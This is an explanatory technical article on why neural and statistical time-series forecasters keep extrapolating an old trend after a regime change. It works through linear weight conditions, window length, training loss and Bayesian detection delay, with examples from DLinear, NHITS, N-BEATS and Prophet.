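# Why neural time-series forecasters keep extrapolating an old trend after conditions change, and why out-of-sample tests can miss it

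## Forecasting networks and changes of regime

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values from its earlier ones. Grid operators forecast hourly electricity demand, shops forecast sales, and finance ministries forecast output and employment. For decades, statisticians and econometricians dominated the field, using formulas with a handful of coefficients. Neural networks now produce many of the forecasts. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets from past data. Any forecaster has to assume that the future will continue the past in some respect, and that assumption fails when the process behind the series changes. A network may then keep predicting a trend that has already ended.

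### From a series to a trained network

A forecasting network takes the last L observations of a series and predicts the next H values. The L observations are the input window, called the context in work on pretrained models, and H is the horizon. The forecast starts from the last known observation, called the forecast origin. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) describe the task as a map from L numbers to H numbers, fitted on pairs of windows.

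The modeller gets the pairs by sliding a frame of length L + H along the historical record, one step at a time. At each position, the first L values are the input and the remaining H are the target. With L = 96 and H = 24, a record of 1,000 observations yields 881 pairs. Because neighbouring frames share 119 of their 120 values, *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), a survey of long-horizon models, describes the samples as strongly dependent. If all 881 pairs come from one long upswing, the network has in effect been trained on only one example of an upswing.

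Training then adjusts the weights to minimize the average error of the predictions. This is usually the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared differences between the H predictions and their outcomes, then averages the results over all pairs. The mean absolute error (MAE) uses absolute differences instead. In *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026), the training set is a list of past forecast origins with one pair for each, and in a plain average a pair from the start of the record counts as much as a pair from last week. Almost all the models in the survey also produce the H predictions in a single pass, which avoids the errors that build up when each prediction is fed back to make the next. It also means that the weights encode how a series of a given shape continues over the whole horizon.

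In a held-out test, the modeller keeps the last part of the record, commonly a fifth of it, out of training and scores the network on that part. A walk-forward test scores forecasts made from successively later starting points, with or without refitting the weights at each. Both tests can miss the failure described here. After testing, modellers usually deploy the network with its weights frozen. Each new observation enters the input window, the oldest drops out, and the network applies the same function to the updated window. Pretrained forecasting models work this way too, except that their developers train them on large collections of series and users apply them to new series without further training.

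### Regimes, breaks and four kinds of change

A regime is a period in which the process that generates a series keeps the same level, slope, variability and relations to other variables. A break is the moment when one regime replaces another. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version in which one linear rule, plus noise, generates the outputs up to a change point and a different linear rule does so afterwards. Its practical examples are a failing component in a control system, a central-bank announcement that changes market volatility, and a public-health measure in the middle of an epidemic. Econometricians use the term "structural break" where machine-learning researchers use "sudden concept drift", and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) notes that the two concepts overlap considerably.

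The simplest change is in the level of a series. For example, a bakery might sell about 200 loaves a day until the bakery across the street closes, and about 260 a day from then on. The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists answer questions from the public, calls an unexpected change in the average value of the data a location shift.

A change of slope is harder to spot at first. If a gym gains ten members a month for three years, then loses ten a month after a cheaper gym opens nearby, the gap between the old trend and actual membership starts at zero and widens by twenty members every month. If the owner tracks the monthly change instead of the total, the same event appears as a sudden drop from +10 to −10, because differencing a series turns a break in its trend into a shift in level (Castle and Hendry, 2019, *Seeing into the Future*). A slope that someone estimated, or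 a network learned, in the old regime is a stale trend once that regime has ended.

The variability of a series can change while its level and slope stay the same. Suppose a bus ride takes 28 to 32 minutes until roadworks begin, and 20 to 40 minutes afterward. The best single prediction is still 30 minutes if early and late errors are equally bad. But the measured errors grow, and *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) points out that a test based on squared errors can report a breakdown for this reason alone. Casini and Perron's review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) concludes that a detected forecast failure does not necessarily mean forecasters should abandon the model.

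The last kind is a change in how the series depends on other variables. When a house is heated by a gas boiler, its electricity use hardly depends on the outdoor temperature. After the owners install a heat pump, electricity use rises on cold days. If they install it in June, the electricity series may look normal until autumn, even though the relation a network has learned between temperature and electricity use has been wrong since the summer.

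### New inputs, or a new continuation of the same inputs

For a trained network, the fourfold distinction matters less than whether a break changes which inputs the network receives or what follows a given input. Researchers call a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), covariate shift. They call a change in the distribution of outcomes for a given input, P(Y | X), concept shift or concept drift, which *Drift Happens* (2026) describes as the case where identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times. Only concept shift can make a correctly learned rule wrong. Suppose a network has correctly learned how much heating a building needs at each outdoor temperature. An exceptionally cold winter brings unusual inputs, but the rule still holds. If the landlord insulates the walls, the building needs less heating at the same temperatures, and the rule is wrong.

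A network learns its rule only where it had data, so unfamiliar inputs can cause errors even when the process has not changed. Hewamalage and colleagues plot forecasts from several machine-learning models for a series that wanders steadily upward. When fitted to the raw values without preprocessing, the models have very little capacity to predict values above the range of the training set, and their forecasts fail there. This failure comes from incomplete learning, and rescaling the data can often fix it.

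Whether two inputs count as "the same" also depends on what the modeller supplies. An office block's consumption drops sharply on Saturday morning. A network that receives only the last twelve hours of readings gets similar inputs on Friday night and Tuesday night, even though the readings that follow are quite different. Adding the day of the week to the inputs allows the network to distinguish the two cases. In *Black-Mamba*, Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026) therefore use "drift" only for variation over time that remains after the model has accounted for all the information available to it.

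Real events do not always fit neatly into one of the two classes. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies sensor replacement and recalibration as changed inputs, and outside interventions and regime changes as changed continuations. But recalibrating a sensor leaves the rule linking a window to its continuation intact only if that rule does not depend on absolute values. Berthelier and colleagues give the counterexample of a signal that saturates, where two windows with the same shape at different heights continue differently because one is close to the ceiling. Most breaks in slope change both the inputs and the continuations. Windows of the old shape are followed by a new continuation, and within a few steps windows of a new shape appear.

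### A series that turns

One artificial series will serve as the example throughout. It rises by 1 unit per step, reaches 100 at step 0, and from then on falls by 1 unit per step:

y(t) = 100 + t for t ≤ 0, and y(t) = 100 − t for t > 0.

The network has L = 96 and H = 24, so with hourly data it takes four days of values as input and forecasts the next day. These sizes are ordinary. Soriano and colleagues use windows of 96 on their real datasets, and Berthelier and colleagues include 24 among the horizons they test. At the forecast origin t = 0, the window contains values that rise in a straight line from 5 to 100. Earlier windows from the same regime had the same shape at lower values and were always followed by 24 more rises, but this one is followed by 24 falls.

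After the break, the old regime can persist in the input window and in the weights. The window clears without intervention: at step 10 it still holds 86 values from the climb and 10 from the descent, and at step 96 the last old value has gone. (The next section covers how much slope the old values contribute in the meantime.) The weights don't change unless someone updates them, either through full retraining or through a series of small corrections as observations come in, known as test-time adaptation. Either kind of update has to wait for evidence, since nobody can fully score a 24-step forecast until 24 steps have passed. This wait is called the label delay.

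Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, isolated the effect of the input window. They generated 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations, then made a second version of each that was identical up to a chosen point, where they added a single jump in level of three times the typical standard deviation. They used three methods to forecast the last 18 values of both versions. Jumps inside the input window of a network that used the preceding 18 observations made its forecasts much worse, while earlier jumps had almost no effect. AutoETS, a classical smoothing method fitted to the whole history, lost a little accuracy after any jump six or more observations back, and handled a jump exactly six back much better than the network did. The researchers work for Nixtla, the company that develops the software, and they call the result expected. The experiment still demonstrates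 the window's effect clearly, but it tested only jumps in level, which leave the slope unchanged.

Old data can also affect forecasts through scaling, even when it lies outside the network's input window. In another experiment from the same paper, on hourly series, the network received only the last 48 observations, yet its error grew from 2.4 to 5.4 times that of a simple seasonal baseline as the retained history lengthened. Each series had been standardised with the mean and spread of its whole retained history, so observations far outside the window still changed the 48 input values. When each window was standardised separately, the ratio stopped growing.

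The comparison by Soriano and colleagues is more useful for judging the role of the weights. They ran one trained network in three ways: frozen, with continuous small updates, and with updates only after persistent errors. On synthetic streams in which they changed the underlying rule, both updating versions did much better than the frozen one in every scenario. On standard benchmarks such as household and industrial electricity consumption, updating made practically no difference, and their diagnostics found material concept drift in only two of the real datasets, exchange rates and road traffic. The synthetic forecasts looked just one step ahead, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a horizon of 24. The pattern still makes sense, because freezing the weights does little harm while the rule they encode holds. Depending on the training data, that rule may be "continue the slope in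 the window" or "climbs last a long time". After the trend turns, only the first rule gives the right answer once the window contains only data from after the turn.

### Error that nobody could avoid

At t = 0 the history contains no sign of the turn. A sensible forecast rises from 101 to 124 while the series falls from 99 to 76, so the errors grow from 2 to 48 units, for an MAE of 25 and an MSE of about 817. Earlier forecasts are also affected, since every origin from t = −23 onward has a horizon that reaches past the break. A forecast made at t = −10 gets its first ten steps right and misses the remaining fourteen by amounts that grow from 2 to 28 in steps of 2. It would be unfair to blame the network for these errors, since Castle and Hendry say that no known method can protect against a shift that comes after the forecast has been made.

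From t = 1, the history includes the first fall. In a series without noise, that single value would be enough to identify the turn. Real series have noise, so one low reading might be an outlier, and even an ideal forecaster needs a few more observations before it adopts the new slope. Avoidable error is therefore the amount by which a forecast's error exceeds that of the best forecast anyone could have made from the same history, which is a milder standard than perfect foresight.

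Dudley and colleagues measured the gap between the two standards. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of 30 examples in which the linear rule switched partway through, and gave different versions different amounts of information about when. They then averaged the errors over 5,000 test sequences, with the switch after the twelfth example. Error rose sharply at the switch in every version, even the one that knew the date in advance, because knowing the date does not reveal the new rule. The versions without the exact date recovered more slowly. Yet a version that knew only the range of possible dates came close to a Bayesian calculation that weighs every candidate date by its probability, which is the best possible with that information. Its slower recovery was therefore mostly due to not knowing the exact date. Every sequence these networks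 were trained on contained a break, which is not true of ordinary forecasters.

Castle and Hendry plot successive eight-quarter forecasts of American GDP through the recession that began in late 2007. Each forecast starts from the latest, lower figure and heads back up towards the old path, so the lines stick out from the actual curve like a hedgehog's spines. These large, avoidable errors persist until close to the bottom of the slump. The forecasts came from econometric models with a built-in pull towards a long-run path, and such models keep predicting a return to the old path until someone revises them or the old conditions come back. A network with a stale trend would produce the same pattern on the example series. Ten steps after the turn, when the series is at 90 and falling, the network would forecast a rise to 114 by the end of the horizon, but the series falls to 66.

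## How an old trend survives in the input window

While the input window contains values from before and after a break, the slope of the next forecast depends on how the model combines them. The simplest method is a weighted sum with fixed weights, for which the effect of the old values can be calculated exactly.

### Weights that continue a straight line

Lags number the values in the window backwards, from lag 0 for the last observation to lag L − 1 for the first. To forecast h steps ahead, the model multiplies the value at each lag i by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products. Each lead h has its own weights, so the running example, with 96 inputs and 24 leads, has 2,304 weights.

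Suppose the series is a straight line, y(s) = a + b·s. The value at lag i is then a + b·t − b·i, and the forecast comes to

(a + b·t) × Σ wᵢ − b × Σ (wᵢ × i).

The true value is a + b·t + b·h. The two agree for every possible line only if

Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ (wᵢ × i) = −h.

The condition on the plain sum, or level condition, keeps the forecast for a flat series at the height of the series. The other, the slope condition, moves the forecast h steps along the line. It requires the sum of each weight times its lag to be negative, and because lags are never negative, some weights must be negative. A linear forecaster that continues trends therefore subtracts some values in the window from others, usually older values from newer ones.

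The shortest example is a line through the last two values. Its weights are 1 + h and −h, so a forecast 24 steps ahead is 25 times the last value minus 24 times the one before. *CHOPtrey* (2016), which covers linking simulations that run on several processor cores, gives the formula for a least-squares line through the last three values. Its weights are 5/6 + h/2, 1/3 and −1/6 − h/2. They add up to 1, which meets the level condition, and multiplying them by their lags of 0, 1 and 2 and adding the results gives −h, which meets the slope condition. A forecast that repeats the last value meets the level condition but fails the slope condition, because its only weight is at lag 0.

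Several well-known forecasting networks are weighted sums of this kind. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced three of them as deliberately crude baselines, which beat much larger transformers in most comparisons on nine standard datasets. Linear is a single layer of weights. DLinear splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, applies a separate layer to each, and adds the results. NLinear subtracts the last value from every value in the window, applies one layer, and adds the last value back.

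DLinear does not handle trends in a special way, although its name and design suggest that it does. A moving average is a weighted sum, even with the padding at both ends that *EMForecaster* (2025) describes, so the whole network is a linear map. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, prove that DLinear can represent exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression. If both layers have the same weights, the split cancels out. Toner and Darlow also prove that NLinear's weights always add up to 1. NLinear therefore has the level condition built in, while DLinear has neither condition built in. In both networks, the slope condition holds only if training produces it.

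Toner and Darlow recover a trained model's weights by feeding in a window of zeros, which returns any constant the model adds, and then windows with a single 1 in each position. Checking the two conditions takes only the window of zeros and two others. With the constant subtracted, the output for a window of ones is Σ wᵢ, and the output for a window that holds i at each lag i is Σ (wᵢ × i). The constant must be zero for the model to continue every line exactly. A constant of +24 at lead 24, for example, would add a climb to every forecast, whatever the window contained. That would be a trend stored in the weights, which the next section covers.

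Continuing a straight line places two conditions on the weights, which use up only two of the 96 degrees of freedom. Growth curves and repeating waves lead to conditions of the same type, so one set of weights can continue a trend and a daily cycle together. *On signal and extraneous roots in Singular Spectrum Analysis* (2010) works out these conditions for rules that compute each value from the ones before. The remaining degrees of freedom can be used to reduce noise. *Recursive and non-recursive filters for sequential smoothing and prediction* (2023) designs predictive filters in this way, with constraints that fix how the filter treats the signal and a minimisation that limits how much noise gets through. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, the weights that meet both straight-line conditions and let through the least noise are those of a least-squares line fitted to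 the whole window. A linear network trained on many noisy lines of very different slopes would end up close to these weights.

### A line fitted across a bend

The slope of a least-squares line is a weighted average of the step-to-step changes in the window. In a window of L observations, a change with j observations on one side and L − j on the other has a weight proportional to j × (L − j). Changes in the middle count most because they separate two large groups of points. The newest change moves only one point, so in a window of 96 observations it has about one twenty-fourth of the weight of a change in the middle.

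Now let a share f of the window lie after a break in slope. For a long window, measure position u from 0 at the newest end to 1 at the oldest. The weights then form the parabola 6u(1 − u), which has an area of 1, and the changes since the break occupy the stretch from 0 to f. Their total weight is the area under that stretch, 3f² − 2f³, and so

fitted slope = old + (new − old) × (3f² − 2f³).

When a tenth of the window is new, the new slope has a weight of just under 3 percent. The weight reaches 16 percent when a quarter of the window is new, and 50 percent when half of it is.

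The table applies the formula to the series that climbs by 1 and then falls by 1. A forecaster can add 24 times the fitted slope to the last observation, or it can read the forecast off the fitted line. Both methods meet the level and slope conditions, so both forecast an unbroken line without error.

| Steps after the break | Share f | Weight of new slope | Fitted slope | Miss at lead 24, from last observation | Miss at lead 24, from fitted line |
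|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | 48 | 48 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.16 | +0.69 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| 72 | 0.75 | 0.84 | −0.69 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| 96 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

(Exact sums for 96 observations change the slopes by less than 0.02 and the misses by about one unit.)

After 24 steps of falling, the series is at 76 and will fall to 52 over the next 24. The forecast that starts from the last observation is 76 + 24 × 0.69, or about 92.5. The forecast error has therefore shrunk by less than a sixth since the turn, even though 24 steps is a full day in hourly data. The fitted slope does not reach zero until step 48, two horizons after the turn.

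After the break, the fitted line's forecast error grows for about 21 steps before it starts to shrink, even though every new observation is evidence of the fall. At step 24, the line still passes through about 103 at the forecast origin, 27 units above the latest observation, and rises to 119.5. But the fitted line is the better choice while the trend holds, because it is much less sensitive to noise. If each observation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, noise alone causes an error of about 3 units in the fitted line's forecast at lead 24, compared with about 10 for the forecast that starts from the last observation.

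Other weights would give a different recovery, but for any weighted sum, the weights fix the recovery rate in advance. An input window that contains a break is the old line plus a bend, and the forecast is the response to the line plus the response to the bend. Doubling the size of the break doubles the response to the bend and changes nothing else. A linear forecaster therefore recovers from a huge break at the same rate as from a barely visible one. In their conclusion, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a one-layer linear network has difficulty with change points.

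The dilution comes from fixed weights, and a method that chooses where to cut the data can avoid it. Abdikhadir (2025), in *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis*, fits a trend of straight segments joined end to end. For a single break, the procedure tries every possible date, fits both slopes by least squares, and keeps the date with the smallest squared error. On the noiseless example series, it would find the slope of −1 almost immediately. With noise, a few low readings can look like a bend, so the procedure needs a rule for rejecting breaks, such as requiring each additional one to reduce the squared error by at least 20 percent. Such a rule also delays detection of a real break. A deep network isn't limited to fixed weights either, and could in principle learn to discount old values after a bend, depending on its training.

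### The price of a shorter window

The obvious remedy is a shorter window. With L = 24, the last value from the climb would be gone after 24 steps instead of 96. The drawback is that fewer points pin down the slope less well. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the variance of the fitted slope is

12σ² / (L × (L² − 1)), or roughly 12σ² / L³.

One of the three factors of L comes from having more points to average, and the other two come from spreading the points over a longer stretch, which gives them more leverage on the slope. Cutting the window to a quarter of its length therefore multiplies the variance by 64 and the typical error by 8. With noise of standard deviation 10, the slope's typical error rises from about 0.04 per step to 0.29, which shifts the forecast at lead 24 by 7 units instead of 0.9. A line through only the last two values would be useless, because its typical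 slope error would be 14 per step, or about 340 units at lead 24.

For the turn in the running example, the short window is still clearly the better choice. At step 24 its slope is right on average, give or take 0.29, while the long window's slope is wrong by 1.69. But the short window's extra noise affects every forecast, including those made in the long stretches when nothing changes. And even 24 steps after a break, the best moment for the short window, the long window estimates the slope more accurately if the slope has changed by less than about 0.35 per step. Because no single length is right for both large and small breaks, some forecasters average over several windows, which a later section examines.

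Benchmark results have favoured long windows for linear models. Zeng and colleagues tried lengths from 24 to 720 for forecasts 720 steps ahead on road traffic and electricity data. The linear models improved considerably as the window grew, while the transformers stayed level or got worse. For their main comparison, they used 336 inputs for the linear models and 96 for the transformers. Traffic and electricity use have strong daily and weekly cycles, so part of the gain probably came from having whole weeks in the window rather than from a steadier slope. Either way, a least-squares slope over 336 hourly inputs, or two weeks, would take a week to reach zero after a turn like the one in the example.

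### Why a jump in level is easier

Suppose instead that the series jumps by 30 units and then continues with its old slope. A forecast that starts from the last observation moves up by 30 as soon as the first new value arrives. One observation is enough to show the new level, apart from noise, whereas it shows almost nothing about a new slope. (Rescaling each window by its own mean, which a later section covers, is slower here, because the mean still includes values from the old level.)

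If the forecaster also fits a slope, the jump still affects the forecast, because it enters the fit as one very large step-to-step change. The resulting false slope is 6f(1 − f) × 30 / L. It starts near zero, peaks when the jump is in the middle of the window, and disappears when the jump leaves. In the running example, the slope peaks after 48 steps at 0.47 per step, which adds about 11 units to the forecast at lead 24. The largest miss is therefore about three-eighths of the jump and comes late, whereas after a break in slope the error is at or near its worst in the first forecasts.

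Leaving out the slope would remove this trace, along with any stale trend. On the example series, a forecast that repeats the last value misses by 24 units at lead 24, both before and after the turn. During the climb, this is much worse than the fitted slope, which gives no error. After the turn, it is better than the anchored forecast in the table until step 48 and worse afterwards.

Either choice can do better on real data. On daily exchange rates, Zeng and colleagues found that repeating the last value gave an MSE of 0.081 at 96 days, the same as DLinear and about 45 percent lower than the best transformer. They attribute the transformers' higher error mainly to wrongly predicted trends. At 720 days, DLinear had the lower MSE, 0.643 against 0.823 for repeating the last value. On traffic data, repeating the last value ignores the daily cycle, and its error at 96 steps was more than six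 times that of the linear models.

### The inserted jumps, measured

In the SynForecast experiment described in the previous section, Sprangers and colleagues measured how a jump in level affects forecast error, depending on the jump's distance from the forecast origin. They tested a neural network called NHITS, AutoETS, and Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from twelve months earlier. Their error measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the average forecast error divided by Seasonal Naive's average error on the series' own past. The table shows how much each jump added to the MASE, averaged over five sets of 300 series.

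| Position of the jump | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump (MASE itself) | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |
| 72 months before the origin | 0 | +0.070 | +0.005 |
| 36 months before | 0 | +0.070 | +0.014 |
| 18 months before | 0 | +0.078 | +0.334 |
| 6 months before | +1.140 | +0.150 | +1.393 |
| 1 month before | +1.620 | +1.441 | +1.903 |
| 6 months after | +1.140 | +1.280 | +1.333 |

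Seasonal Naive copies the last twelve months, so its forecasts can be checked by hand. If a jump occurred six months before the forecast origin, half of those months are still at the old level, and they supply 12 of the 18 forecasts. A jump six months after the origin also makes 12 forecasts wrong, and it increases the error by the same amount. Missing the jump in all 18 forecasts would therefore increase the error by about 1.7.

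On the same scale, ignoring the jump completely would add about 2.0 to the error for NHITS and 1.9 for AutoETS. With six observations from the new level, NHITS avoided only about a third of that increase and AutoETS more than nine-tenths. These fractions are rough because absolute errors don't add up exactly, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. NHITS was the most accurate of the three without a jump, but a jump six months back nearly tripled its error, to about 2.1, while the error for AutoETS stayed below 1. With only one observation after the jump, all three did badly, as any method might.

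Even a jump six years back added 0.07 to the error of AutoETS, probably because it affects the smoothing constants, which AutoETS fits to the whole record. A jump 18 months back, at the edge of the NHITS window, increased that network's error by 0.334, but this result is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.229.

NHITS had considerable trouble with a jump in level, which should be an easy kind of break according to the algebra. A forecast that started from the last observation would have followed the jump almost at once, so the window contained the information, but the trained network made little use of it. Six observations show a new level fairly clearly but a new slope much less clearly, so the network would probably take longer to adjust to a change of slope, which the experiment did not include.

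## How training teaches a network that trends continue

A deep network can learn to discount old values after a break, but only if doing so lowers its error on the training data. When breaks are rare in that data, the forecast with the lowest average error usually continues the trend.

### The forecast with the lowest average error

Suppose that many of the training windows rise with slope b. After a share p of these windows, the series breaks at the forecast origin and continues with slope b′. After the others, it continues with slope b. The windows look alike in both cases, so the network has to make the same forecast for all of them. If that forecast starts from the last observation and has slope s, its average squared error at lead h is

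h² × [(1 − p) × (s − b)² + p × (s − b′)²],

which is smallest when

s = (1 − p) × b + p × b′.

With b = 1, b′ = −1 and p = 0.02, the best slope is 0.96. In the running example, the network would forecast a rise from 100 to about 123 over 24 steps and miss by 47 units, compared with 48 if the training data had contained no breaks. The breaks therefore barely change the forecast. Training has still worked as intended, because a slope of 0.96 gives the lowest average squared error over all the rising windows. At lead 24, that error is 45.2 for a slope of 0.96, 46.1 for a slope of 1, and 2,258 for a slope of −1.

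The error measure used in training also matters. Squared error favours the mean of the possible futures and absolute error favours the median, as Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. As long as fewer than half of the windows precede a break, the median future is the old trend, so training on absolute error does not push the network to lower its slope at all. Some networks assign a probability to each of many ranges of values and are trained with a measure called cross-entropy. Their forecast can include a 2 percent chance of a reversal, although the single most likely future is still the old trend. Yu and colleagues show the difference on a series that jumps at random between 0 and 1. A pretrained model trained on squared error forecast values near the middle, while one trained with cross-entropy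 forecast either 0 or 1.

Breaks can also come later in the horizon. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending at every step, and the series stays flat once it has ended. If φ is the chance that the trend survives one more step, the best forecast at lead h under squared error is the last observation plus

b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ).

For trends that last 50 steps on average, φ is 0.98, and the forecast rises by 18.8 units over 24 steps instead of 24 units. For trends that last 1,000 steps on average, it rises by 23.7 units.

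Statisticians call this forecast a damped trend. Gardner and Mckenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, noted that most methods of the time extended any trend indefinitely, although damping or ignoring trends that were unlikely to persist could improve accuracy. They later derived, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, a model for which the method is optimal and in which the damping factor measures the trend's persistence. Damping has also done well in practice. *Why the damped trend works* cites a 2008 review that called it a benchmark for all other methods to beat. A network trained on enough series could learn similar damping, and the amount would depend on how long trends lasted in its training data.

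The learned slope becomes wrong when breaks are more frequent in use than they were in training. If 20 percent of the rising windows now precede a reversal, the best slope is 0.6, but a frozen network still uses 0.96. Its average squared error at lead 24 is 443, of which 369 would remain even with the best slope. So the outdated slope accounts for only about a sixth of the error in forecasts made before any sign of the break. The avoidable share can become much larger afterwards, if the network responds slowly to the new observations. (Relations between variables can go out of date in the same way, as a later section shows for German power prices.)

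### How a calm record slows the response

Bayes' rule shows how much delay a low expectation of breaks can justify. Suppose a series fluctuates around a known level with independent, normally distributed noise, and on one known date the level may have risen by one standard deviation. A forecaster gives this shift a prior probability π, based on how often such shifts happened in the past. Each new observation then multiplies the odds of a shift by the observation's likelihood at the new level divided by its likelihood at the old level.

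If x is the observation's distance from the old level in standard deviations, the natural logarithm of this ratio is x − 0.5. After a real shift, x averages 1, so the log odds grow by 0.5 per step on average. They reach even odds after about

n = 2 × ln((1 − π) / π)

steps. With a prior of 0.05, this takes about 6 steps. With a prior of 0.001, it takes about 14. Making breaks fifty times rarer therefore adds eight steps, because the prior enters only through its logarithm.

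The size of the shift has a stronger effect, because the evidence per step grows with the square of that size. The table also includes the turn in the running example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the gap between the old and new lines widens by 2 units, or 0.2 standard deviations, at every step. The evidence from step k therefore averages 0.02 × k².

| Prior probability of a break | Steps to even odds, shift of 0.5 SD | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 2 SD | Turn from +1 to −1, noise SD 10 |
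|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 56 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 111 | 28 | 7 | 13 |

These figures assume that the date and size of the possible break and the amount of noise are known, so the forecaster only has to infer whether the break happened. A real forecaster has to allow for many dates and sizes, so it takes longer to detect a break. The figures also use average evidence, but the evidence varies widely between series. Fourteen steps after a shift of one standard deviation, the log evidence averages 7, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

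Even so, the last column can be compared with the least-squares line of the previous section, whose slope took 48 steps to reach zero. A Bayesian forecaster that averages the two slopes, weighted by their probabilities, reaches zero when they are equally likely, which takes about 10 steps with a prior of 0.001. By step 48, the log evidence would average about 760, which no sensible prior could outweigh. A calm training record can therefore justify a delay of several steps, but a delay of two horizons means the forecaster uses the evidence poorly.

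Some networks learn to weigh evidence almost optimally. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained several types of network to predict the next digit in sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one changed abruptly at points that the networks had to infer from the digits. The researchers drew these change points from distributions for which they could calculate the optimal Bayesian predictions. With the best of ten random starting points, every type came close to the optimum, except that simple recurrent networks did slightly worse on one of the distributions. When all the segments had the same length, the networks stored the timing of the changes in their weights and predicted as well as a method that was given the change points in advance.

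That knowledge can reduce accuracy on data with different breaks. Genewein and colleagues also tested networks on sequences of 512 digits, in which a change was most likely at the midpoint, step 256. The networks had trained only on sequences half as long, and they assigned a lower probability to a change at step 256 than the optimal method did. This helped all of them except the transformer when no change came, but reduced accuracy when one did. The experiments used only binary data, and the researchers say it is speculative whether the results extend to more complex data.

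A forecaster that gives breaks a small probability does much better than one that rules them out. A forecaster's loss on each outcome can be measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. If a Bayesian forecaster gives the correct hypothesis a prior weight w, its total loss is at most ln(1/w) higher than if it had known that hypothesis from the start, however long the sequence. This limit is about 3.0 for a weight of 0.05 and 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. With a weight of zero there is no limit, and the forecaster might never stop extrapolating the old trend.

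A network trained on a single record may have very few turns to learn from. Suppose 1,000 observations contain one turn, near the middle. Of the 881 training pairs, 24 have a window with no turn followed by a turn within the horizon, and another 95 have the turn inside the window. All 119 of these pairs show the same event. If the record contains no turn, the network gets no examples of what follows a window that contains one.

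The network must also be able to do the calculation. According to Genewein and colleagues, some setting of the weights has to reproduce the Bayesian forecast, and training has to find it. A linear forecaster fails the first requirement because its weights are fixed. Dudley and colleagues prove that suitable transformers exist for their version of the problem, and that the number of layers and parameters needed depends on how much information the transformers receive about the date of the break. Their proof does not establish whether ordinary training finds such weights. *TS-Fault* (2026) measured large errors in pretrained models on series with altered structure, and offers strong learned expectations as a plausible but untested explanation.

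### Trends built into the model

Some models also have a trend in their design. N-BEATS, a deep network that Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, introduced, has a version with separate trend and seasonal parts. Its trend blocks can output only a polynomial of low degree, such as 2 or 3:

θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² + …,

where t runs from 0 at the first forecast step to just under 1 at the last. Fully connected layers calculate the coefficients θ from the input window. Each block also estimates the part of the window that it can explain, and subtracts it before passing the rest to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts.

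This design makes the trend smooth but lets it rise or fall. In the running example with 24 forecast steps, θ₀ = 101 and θ₁ = 24 continue the climb, while θ₀ = 99 and θ₁ = −24 give the correct descent. Any stale trend comes from the layers that calculate these coefficients, which learn from the training data like any others.

The polynomial also makes little difference to accuracy. Oreshkin and colleagues compared the polynomial version with a generic one that had no built-in trend or seasonality. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, both had an average percentage error of 11.17. On a set of tourism series, the generic version did slightly better, with 18.47 percent against 18.97. Removing the trend blocks therefore would not guarantee that the network avoids stale trends, since a generic network can learn to continue trends just as well.

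Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook that isn't a neural network, has a more rigid trend. It fits a curve over time that combines a trend, seasonal cycles and holiday effects. *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017) describes the standard trend as straight segments joined end to end. The slope can change only at candidate dates, and a penalty keeps most of the changes close to zero. The forecast continues the last slope beyond the end of the data.

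The choice of candidate dates can make that last slope stale. According to Prophet's *Trend Changepoints* documentation, the software by default spreads 25 candidates evenly over the first 80 percent of the history, to leave enough data for projecting the trend forward and to avoid fitting random fluctuations at the end. With three years of daily data, the last 219 days contain no candidates. If the trend turns at the end of those three years and the user keeps refitting on the growing history, another 274 days must pass before the turn falls within the first 80 percent. Until then, Prophet has to fit a single straight segment across the bend at each refit, which mixes the old and new slopes.

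Users can cut the wait from 274 days to about 122 by extending the candidates to the first 90 percent of the history. They can also enter the dates of known events, such as a product launch, or weaken the penalty on slope changes. But a more flexible trend is also more likely to fit a new slope to a few noisy weeks. *NeuralProphet* (2021) describes a related model, with neural-network components, that makes a similar compromise. By default, its last segment covers 15 percent of the training data, and its forecasts extend that segment's slope.

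Prophet's uncertainty intervals also depend on past breaks. The software calculates them by simulating future slope changes with the same average frequency and size as those it found in the history. After a calm history, the simulated changes are few or small, so the intervals are narrow even though the user has little evidence about breaks. Taylor and Letham call the assumption that future changes will resemble past ones fairly strong, and do not expect the intervals to contain the outcome exactly as often as their stated level implies.

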